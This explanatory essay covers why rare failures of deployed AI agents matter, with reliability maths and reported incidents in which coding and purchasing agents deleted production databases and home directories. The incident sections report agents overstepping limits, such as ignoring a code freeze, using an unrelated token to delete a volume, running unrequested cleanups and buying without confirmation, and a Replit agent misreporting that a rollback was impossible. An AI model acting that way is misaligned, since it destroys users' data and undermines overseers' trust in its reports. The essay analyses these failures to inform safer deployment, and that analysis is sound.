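# When one rare failure of a deployed AI agent is itself the harm

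## Why one failure can be enough

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only writes text. Companies use agents to edit code, answer customers, update records and move money. Most of these actions do no harm, but a rare accident in ordinary use can do serious harm. After thousands of correct actions, an agent can take one that destroys data, sends funds to the wrong place or injures a patient, even if nobody attacks the system or intends the damage. Agents have already deleted live company databases this way.

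### Agents, tool calls and production systems

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The model works in a loop. It reads the task and a list of available tools, then writes a request to use one of them. A surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next request. The loop continues until the model stops. Each request is known as a tool call, and a single call can run a command, make a payment or change a record.

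Software firms usually keep more than one copy of a system. Customers or patients depend on the production copy, and engineers test changes on a staging copy, where a mistake does little harm. The same command can delete a table in either copy, so the harm depends largely on which one the agent has connected to.

A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something valuable that the user did not ask to lose. An irreversible action has effects that nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. The two overlap only in part. Deleting a file that has a good backup is destructive but reversible, while an email to a customer is irreversible and usually harmless. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues for agents that abstain when unsure, calls a chatbot's failure informational and an agent's failure operational, because a reader can correct a wrong sentence but a wrong tool call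 has already changed something.

Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The second figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The company warns that such reassuring averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

### One success against one failure

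Some AI threats need the system to succeed only once. For example, an attacker might use a model to look for a way into a server and lose nothing when an attempt fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. A defender who looked only at the average success rate would underestimate this threat, which depends on peak capability, the best a system can do when it succeeds.

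A bank that runs an agent on live accounts cannot discard the agent's bad attempts, so it has to care about worst-case reliability, which means how often and how badly the system fails across all the conditions it will meet in use.

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* explains two measures used in agent testing. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. An agent that completes a task nine times in ten scores almost 100% on pass@10 and about 35% on pass^10. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), an engineer working on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, objects to how often people use pass@k, the more flattering measure, for agents. Even pass^k is only a rough guide to accidents, because it counts an unfinished task and a deleted database as the same failure.

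Harm can also build up without any decisive error. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that no single decision matters much, but things still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans do not understand. Protection against a single bad action may not prevent this gradual harm, or vice versa.

### The compounding formula

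Let p be the failure rate per action, meaning the probability that a single action causes the harm in question, and let n be the number of actions. One action passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If p stays the same and the actions are independent of one another, all n pass without harm with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one harmful action is what remains:

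P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the attacker's formula with "harm" in place of "success". It gives a probability, unlike the expected number of harmful actions, np, which can exceed 1.

Suppose a firm runs 50 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. That is 10,000 actions a day, so the firm should expect one daily failure on average. About 63% of days will have at least one failure, and about 26% will have two or more.

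The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. A footnote approximates the probability of at least one harmful output as np, the number of queries times the chance of harm per query, which is 1 here. The approximation is good when np is far below 1. At np = 1 the probability is 63%, although the paper's claim about the average holds.

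If the agents were a hundred times safer, with p at 1 in a million, the chance of a failure on a given day would drop to 1%. But over a year the firm's agents take 3.65 million actions, so it should expect 3.65 failures, and the chance of at least one is about 97%. To bring the yearly chance down to 1%, p would have to be around 1 in 360 million, and a few thousand clean test runs are far too few to establish a rate that low.

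Most actions cannot do serious damage, so n is too large. If Anthropic's share of 0.8% held for this firm, its agents would take about 80 irreversible actions a day, or 29,000 a year. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on those actions alone, the chance of at least one failure in a year would still be about 95%.

The same compounding means that an agent can complete some tasks that an operator can't rely on it to complete. METR, a research non-profit, summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled the risk of failure as constant for each minute of human work. Under that model, the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%, and each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by about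 ten. An agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about nine minutes at 99% and under one minute at 99.9%.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a constant p and independent actions. Neither assumption is safe.

Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curves he relied on cannot establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls within every task. A constant rate is therefore a convenient assumption with no firm evidence for it.

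When the probability of failure differs from one action to the next, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest probabilities. Small differences in wording can change the probability greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 went from less than one in a million to 19%. Both studies measured harmful text, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to tool calls. Still, an operator who measures p on typical requests may know little about p in the unusual situation where the accident happens.

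One mistake can also make the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models do the trivial task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were no less prone to this. Recent models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, so the worry is weaker for current agents, though the general point still holds.

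Failures also cluster across runs and across agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at METR's repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If each run were independent and its chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Part of the gap presumably comes from tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests. Zhao adds that true dependence is most likely among runs launched together on shared infrastructure. In either case, an agent that fails in a situation once will probably fail in it again.

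Software engineers once hoped to gain reliability by running several separately written programs side by side. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if the programs' faults are independent, the chance that a majority fails together shrinks exponentially as programs are added. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea on a million random cases and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far too often for their faults to be independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a repeat with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 models, again found substantial common failure. Using models from several vendors may not help much. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weak models from the same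 company did.

This kind of dependence doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes them happen together. Suppose the 50 agents, with p still at 1 in 10,000, all meet the same situations at the same moment and fail together or not at all. The average is still one failure a day, but only about one day in 50 brings any failure, and that day usually brings 50. The chance of at least one failure in a day falls from 63% to 2%, yet the firm is arguably worse off, because its staff and backups have to cope with all 50 failures at once.

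### Why an error rate misleads

Counting errors treats them as equally harmful. The standard correction is to multiply the probability of each error by the loss it would cause. *CASEL* (2026), a proposal for deciding when an agent should go ahead with an action, defines the expected loss of one action this way and notes that expected losses add up over many actions whether or not the failures are independent.

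An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. A human clerk and an agent do the same job:

| Error | Frequency per action | Cost each time | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, ordinary | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.50 |
| Agent, ordinary | 1 in 5,000 | $500 | $0.10 |
| Agent, catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2.00 |

The agent makes about a fifth as many errors as the clerk, but its expected harm is $2.10 per action, roughly four times the clerk's 50 cents. Nearly all of the agent's $2.10 is tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from rare, very large losses.

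At 10,000 actions a day, a month's trial would cover 300,000 actions and have a 74% chance of ending without the catastrophic error. In that case, the firm would see about $30,000 in losses from the agent, compared with the $150,000 the clerks would have cost it, and would reasonably call the trial a success.

The example favors the clerk by assuming that the clerk never makes a catastrophic error. Real employees also wipe databases, so a fair comparison would include rare catastrophic errors for both. With the example's numbers, the agent would match the clerk if its catastrophic error rate were 1 in 5 million instead of 1 in a million, or if something capped the loss at $400,000.

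Expected loss may understate the problem for a small firm, which can absorb 4,000 losses of $500 spread over years but may not survive a single loss of $2 million. Insurers hold reserves against such events. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes extending this practice to agents by charging each action a conservative price and allowing it only if the remaining reserve covers that price.

### From error to catastrophe

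The same misreading of an instruction can cause a $500 loss or a $2 million one, depending on what the agent is connected to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the problem before the harm occurred. The ratings are its authors' judgement and have not been empirically validated, but the criteria are sensible.

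The first safeguard is to limit the agent's authority, since an agent without permission to delete a database ordinarily cannot delete it by accident. Operators can also require approval for individual actions, either from a human through a permission prompt or from an automatic check, which is a separate program or model that allows or blocks each proposed action. The check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, so the remaining rate of harm is p times the miss rate. If p is 1 in 10,000, a check that misses one harmful action in ten would reduce the rate to 1 in 100,000. At 10,000 actions a day, that is still about one failure every ten days.

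An agent can act so fast that nobody has time to notice a mistake and stop it. A clerk deleting the wrong records by hand may stop at the third, but an agent can finish the job before anyone has read the log. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites an example from before language models, the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

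Reach is how much one action, or one fleet of agents, can affect. A single command may change one record or every record. Small exposures also add up, and checks on individual actions miss the total. In the experiments in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), such checks approved every action, yet the fleet exceeded its limit on irreversible exposure by up to 48 times.

An agent's error becomes a permanent loss, rather than just an incident, when it can't be undone. Irreversibility also makes an early mistake worse than a late one. *Designing for Doubt* describes an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step and bases every later step on it. If one of those later steps is irreversible, that step limits which corrections are still possible when somebody finds the mistake.

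## Reported cases of agents destroying data and systems

Since mid-2025, users of coding agents have regularly reported that an agent accidentally deleted live data during ordinary work. Most of the reports are social media posts, and few include a full log of what the agent did. The evidence is stronger for three cases, in which a company behind one of the products involved publicly confirmed at least part of the story.

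### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service where users describe software in plain language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it daily. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. He later complained that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it amounted to a text instruction. According to Fortune, the agent ran commands without his approval during the freeze and wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Only the agent reported an obstacle. When Lemkin questioned it, it said it had panicked after some database queries came back empty.

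The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database, and that it had destroyed every earlier version. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his 19 July post, which appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Replit's own quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes. A user who believed the agent could have given up on data that was still recoverable.

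Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and he called this unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which suggests that the agent had been able to reach live data during development work.

The deletion is well documented, but the events leading up to it are not, because Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of actions. The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for a project he had built in a few days to try out the tool. The same agent had earlier filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, and Lemkin reported that it broke a new freeze within seconds on 20 July.

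### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning some login details did not match what the system expected. It set out to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated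 to the task.

Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also be used to delete production volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds, without requiring confirmation.

The volume held both the live data and its backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

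Railway recovered the data. Its statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that PocketOS was running again "with all their data". The agent's request had made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, but Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane credited Railway's chief executive with restoring the data within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* includes Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked whether all the data was restored.

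Accounts that rely only on Crane's first post therefore describe a temporary loss as permanent. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a register of AI incidents that includes an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The entry's text, which the register labels as AI-generated, reports significant data loss and a 30-hour outage but does not mention a recovery. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's subtitle, where it refers to the period his post covered.

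Accounts of the task differ too. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Crane wrote that the task was in staging. These accounts can both be true, because an agent with an account-wide token can reach production from a staging task. Abdelwahab supports Crane's central point that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it did so as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

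Crane and Railway disagree more sharply about the token. Crane claimed that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. He also acknowledged that users could undo a deletion made through the dashboard for 48 hours, while one made through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

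This is the best-supported of the three cases because the customer and the host agree on the request, the token and the recovery. Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement by the time Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, and neither the post nor Railway's statement establishes why the model deleted the volume.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, July 2026

In July 2026, several developers reported unexpected deletions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's newest flagship model. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup OthersideAI, lost almost every file on his Mac during a cleanup task, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026). Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a whole production database after the agent ran what Vaughan calls "destructive integration tests", which Lemos had not requested.

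eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recounts Joey Kudish's report that the agent finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not asked for. It passed a wrong or incomplete file path to a subagent (a second agent it had started to do part of the work), which began deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups and recovered.

OpenAI investigated what Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, called a handful of reports of Codex deleting files. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced his explanation. The deletions most commonly happened when the user had turned on full-access mode and was running Codex without its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent's commands can change. Auto review, an automatic check on high-risk actions, was also off. In those conditions,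 the model would try to use the variable $HOME for a temporary directory and delete the user's real home directory by mistake.

On Mac and Linux computers, $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. A script can temporarily point it at an empty folder, so that a program under test saves its settings there, and then delete that folder. If the change is not in effect where the delete command runs, $HOME still refers to the real folder, and the same command deletes the user's documents. This was presumably the mistake.

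This explanation fits Shumer's loss well, but it doesn't obviously cover Lemos's database. Kudish described a wrong path passed between agents, which may or may not be the same fault. Sottiaux spoke only of the most common circumstances, but later accounts made stronger claims. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported that the fault "almost always" occurs in full-access mode, and Vaughan wrote that every reported deletion had happened in that mode with no sandbox.

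A later report neither fits Vaughan's rule nor refutes it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reported that the contents of a friend's Documents folder vanished on 22 September 2026, the day they first used Codex on that Mac. The sandbox was on, and the agent was set to ask for approval. The session log contained no command that deleted or moved the folder. Codex may have caused the loss in a way the log did not record, or something else on the computer may have caused it.

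OpenAI first responded by changing the standing instructions that Codex gives the model, steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards to the software around the model. Sottiaux also said such deletions were extremely rare, according to Slashdot, but gave no number of sessions or actions. In August he described further changes, according to a machine-written summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, strengthened its checks on dangerous deletion commands and added safety training against destructive behaviour. The company had recorded related behaviour in tests before it released the model.

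### Other reported losses

The Financial Times linked a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. It cited people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro make changes and the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It did not deny that its engineers were using Kiro, so the dispute is mostly about how to describe the cause.

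Amazon's reply is fair but incomplete. Tighter permissions would have stopped the change whoever made it, but wide permissions don't delete anything on their own. The token at PocketOS sat harmlessly in a file until an agent searched for it and used it for a purpose nobody had intended.

In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted two and a half years of student records from an online course platform run by Alexey Grigorev. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. He had moved to a new computer without that file, so the agent began creating duplicates of resources that already existed. While cleaning up the duplicates, the agent used an old copy of the file, which listed the live system, and ran the command that destroys everything listed in it. AWS restored the data about a day later from a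 snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account. The main source is his published post-mortem, in which he is unusually candid about his own part in the accident.

A case from September 2026 apparently ended in permanent loss. A developer had Claude Code run eleven repair jobs on copies of his project and told it to leave the working files alone. Ten went smoothly, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The other job had to rebuild a test copy of the project, but the script for this could not refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script.

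The test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the cleanup script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the Git version history that might have restored them, and the developer admitted that he had not been keeping a proper copy on GitHub. The only source for this account is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, although one of the TechRadar articles drew on an archived copy.

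Another accident happened in August 2026, when Claude was testing a script for the developer Sebastien Guillemot. The script was meant to delete temporary files that agents leave behind, and Claude tested whether it would block the deletion of his home directory. The script correctly marked the directory as dangerous, but the cleanup step after the test reused the variable that held the test's target and deleted the directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had no daily backup but recovered most of the data from version control, session logs and other traces.

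Several reported cases are less well documented. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the GitHub user lasertiger claimed that an agent running GPT-6 Sol caused more than $10,000 in costs, but nobody has verified the claim. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted a television edit. In November the law professor William Baude reportedly lost lecture notes to an agent and recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps copies of files on its own servers.

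### The common pattern

Four conditions recur in these accidents: the agent meets an obstacle, it acts on a wrong guess about what its command will affect, it has more authority than the task needs, and no separate backup exists. The table lists the cases with enough detail to compare.

| Case | Obstacle | Error about scope | Authority | Separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Empty queries, by the agent's account | Unknown | A development agent could change live data | Yes, though the agent denied it |
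| PocketOS | Credential mismatch | Expected to affect only staging, by the agent's account | Account-wide token | Railway's, unknown to the customer |
| Kudish | None, the task was finished | Wrong or incomplete path | Access to the home directory | Yes |
| Grigorev | Missing resource file | Old file listed the live system | Could destroy live cloud resources | AWS's, invisible to the customer |
| September 2026 files | Script could not refresh the copy | Followed links into live folders | Could delete live files | No |
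| Guillemot | None reported | Reused a variable that held the home directory | Access to the home directory | No daily backup |

Few of the accidents clearly show all four conditions. The most common condition is an error about scope. In most of these cases the command was valid and ran as written, but its target path, identifier or variable referred to something other than what the task required. This kind of error is hard to spot from the command alone.

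Several accidents happened during cleanup, when nothing was blocking the agent. Coding agents constantly create temporary files and have to remove them, so a simple rule against deletion would interfere with many harmless actions. The command that eventually empties a home directory is almost the same as the ones an agent has used to clean up correctly hundreds of times.

Abdelwahab suggests that people handle these situations better because they know that production and staging differ even when an API treats them alike, and because they usually stop and ask for help when they notice a mistake. He may be right about the typical engineer, but he offers no comparison of error rates, and his company had an interest in explaining why an interface that had worked for engineers for years failed with an agent.

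The damage depended heavily on backups. PocketOS and Grigorev got their data back because a hosting company held a copy that the customer didn't know about or couldn't see. Neither had planned for this, so the next customer may not be able to recover their data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on more than 150 user reports, observes that an agent can do little except apologise once it has detected the damage. A recovery can also come too late to prevent harm. The rental firms' customers were at the counter on Saturday morning, before the database was restored.

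### Why a confession is not evidence of cause

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The reply listed the rules the agent had broken and stated that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presented this as an admission "on the record", and many news reports repeated it.

A language model produces an explanation as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. Here the conversation presumably contained the project's rules, the request that deleted the volume, and a question implying that the agent was at fault. An apology that matches the rules to the events is a likely continuation, whether or not it describes the process that led to the deletion. The model has no log of that process to consult, apart from any reasoning it wrote out beforehand.

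A log of tool calls could show whether the agent read Railway's documentation before it acted, but not whether it "guessed", as it said in its reply. The agent also overstated its guilt when it claimed to have violated every principle it was given. The rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, though it may have gone against the spirit of the rule.

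The Replit agent's statements were less reliable. It was wrong about the rollback, and it claimed to have destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week. It also claimed to have panicked, but nothing in the published record supports panic, a human emotion, as a cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about the PocketOS story because some of its details came from the chatbot.

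Better evidence would include the commands the agent ran, the host's records of the requests it received, and whatever the model wrote before the deletion. Investigators could also recreate the situation in a copy of the system and run the agent many times to see which changes to the prompt or permissions made the deletion more or less likely. OpenAI's account of the $HOME error is closer to this standard because it identifies a specific fault in a command and is based on more than one report. However, the account comes from the company that sells the model, and Sottiaux's description of the error as an "honest mistake" adds nothing to the technical finding.

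An agent's report of what happened can be useful even when its explanation is worthless. In the September 2026 case, the agent told the developer in a message to stop and read because it had broken something, which he could confirm by checking his files.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the public accounts of these accidents, because they don't give the number of failures or the number of actions the agents took. The companies that run the agents know roughly how many actions they take, but the accounts don't include that figure for the relevant period or product. Sottiaux's claim that the Codex deletions were extremely rare may well be true, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate a probability from it.

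Cyera, which sells data-security products and so benefits from a large number, has counted 188 cases. Any such count depends on what the compiler includes, and even a perfect one would leave the accident rate almost unknown without the number of actions agents took. If 188 was the true total and agents took 10 billion actions in the same period, the rate would be about 1 in 53 million. If agents took only 100 million actions and users reported one accident in a hundred, it would be about 1 in 5,300. Both sets of assumptions are invented but plausible, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of 10,000. A firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would expect about two accidents a day at the higher rate and about one every 15 years at the lower.

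Reporting is also selective. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while a developer who restores a folder from backup in five minutes has little reason to write about it, and companies have good reasons to keep outages private. Some reports may also blame an agent for something it did not do, and the log from the September forum post does not rule this out in that case. Nobody knows whether underreporting or false blame distorts the record more, but unreported incidents are probably far more common than false reports.

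Uneventful use rarely makes the news, so an account of it is a useful corrective to a collection of disasters. The software developer Fabio Akita (2026), in *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?*, described running coding agents without permission prompts for five months, during which none deleted anything he had not asked it to. When he reads of a deletion, he first suspects that the user wrote a poor prompt. One careful user's clean record is weak evidence for that view, since many users would have clean records even if accidents happened regularly across all users.

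The same gap makes it hard to compare models or settings. Lemos wrote that he had never lost a database to any other model, and the cluster of reports in July made GPT-5.6 Sol look unusually dangerous. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the growth in its use that same week as "insane", and a model with many new users will produce more reports even if its failure rate is no higher. Vaughan's observation about full-access mode has the same weakness. If most heavy users of Codex worked in that mode, most accidents would occur there anyway. A stronger argument for the sandbox is that it stops commands from changing files outside the project, so they cannot empty a home directory.

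## Errors in payments, trading and medical care

A company can restore a lost database if someone has kept a copy, but no backup can reverse a mistaken payment or an injury to a patient. A firm that pays the wrong person has to recover the money from whoever now holds it, and a doctor can treat an injury but often cannot undo it.

### Which payments an operator can reverse

The cost of a payment error depends largely on the type of payment. A merchant can refund a card purchase, and if it refuses, the buyer can ask the card issuer to reverse the charge. A bank transfer is harder to recover because the recipient's bank, and often the recipient, has to cooperate. Once the network has confirmed a cryptocurrency transfer, usually only the recipient can return the money. Stock exchanges can cancel some obviously mistaken trades, but the rules are narrow, so a firm that has bought the wrong shares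 usually has to sell them at the market price.

In an early, well-known case from February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tried Operator, an OpenAI agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, it works in a web browser by reading screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. In under ten minutes, it had bought the eggs for $31.43, including delivery.

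The AI Incident Database's entry *Operator* summarises the request as a price comparison. Fowler's words were more ambiguous, since a person who asks for eggs to be delivered might want someone to buy them. Operator should have asked him to confirm the purchase in either case. OpenAI told the Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording implies that Operator had skipped confirmations at other times, but OpenAI didn't say how often. Operator also needed Fowler's logins to search the grocery services, and a login that shows prices usually allows purchases too. The token at PocketOS likewise gave an agent more authority than its task required.

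A year later, an agent called Lobstar Wilde made a much larger error with a payment that only the recipient could return. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created the agent and gave it a cryptocurrency wallet on 20 February 2026, according to ForkLog. Its goal was to turn $50,000 into $1 million. Two days later, a user on X asked it for 4 units of SOL, a widely traded cryptocurrency, to pay for his uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million units of a token associated with the agent.

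Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued the transfer at about $442,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, put it at roughly $250,000. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. He might not have received either estimated value by selling them all, because large sales of a thinly traded token push its price down.

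The blockchain publicly records the transfer, but the cause is uncertain. Sikder reported that the agent sent 1,000 times the intended amount, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) instead blamed a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance, so that it treated its whole holding as a recent purchase. The crash better explains why the agent sent everything, because a thousandfold error would match the entire balance only by coincidence. The agent's post that it had meant to send four dollars also doesn't fit a thousandfold error, since a thousandth of the transfer would have been worth about $250 to $440.

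Lobstar Wilde is weak evidence about ordinary finance because it was a public experiment with a novelty token, whose price rose by about 32% afterwards. Documented losses from agents in banks or refund departments are harder to find, although agents do make financial errors in simulated customer-service tests such as τ-bench. This may be because a bank can correct a mistaken refund without announcing it, and many banks probably give agents little authority over payments.

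### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The most detailed account of a runaway financial error is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found when it investigated a failure of controls at Knight Capital. Knight was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The error happened in 2012 and did not involve AI.

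Knight's order-routing program, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it was switched on.

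In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. On 27 July Knight began installing the code on the eight servers. A technician missed one and nobody checked the work, so the flag still activated Power Peg on that server.

An internal system sent the first warnings at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, in emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

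After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

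Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Closing these positions cost Knight more than $460 million. The loss was only about 7% of the positions' combined value, but they were so large that it was ruinous.

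The comparison with AI agents is limited because Power Peg failed the same way each time. A simple test of the eighth server would probably have exposed it, whereas a language model may handle a situation correctly in a test and wrongly in use. The lessons from the slow human response and from Knight's handling of an earlier accident apply more readily to agents. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The SEC found that Knight fixed that specific problem without asking more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

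### Medical advice and errors of omission

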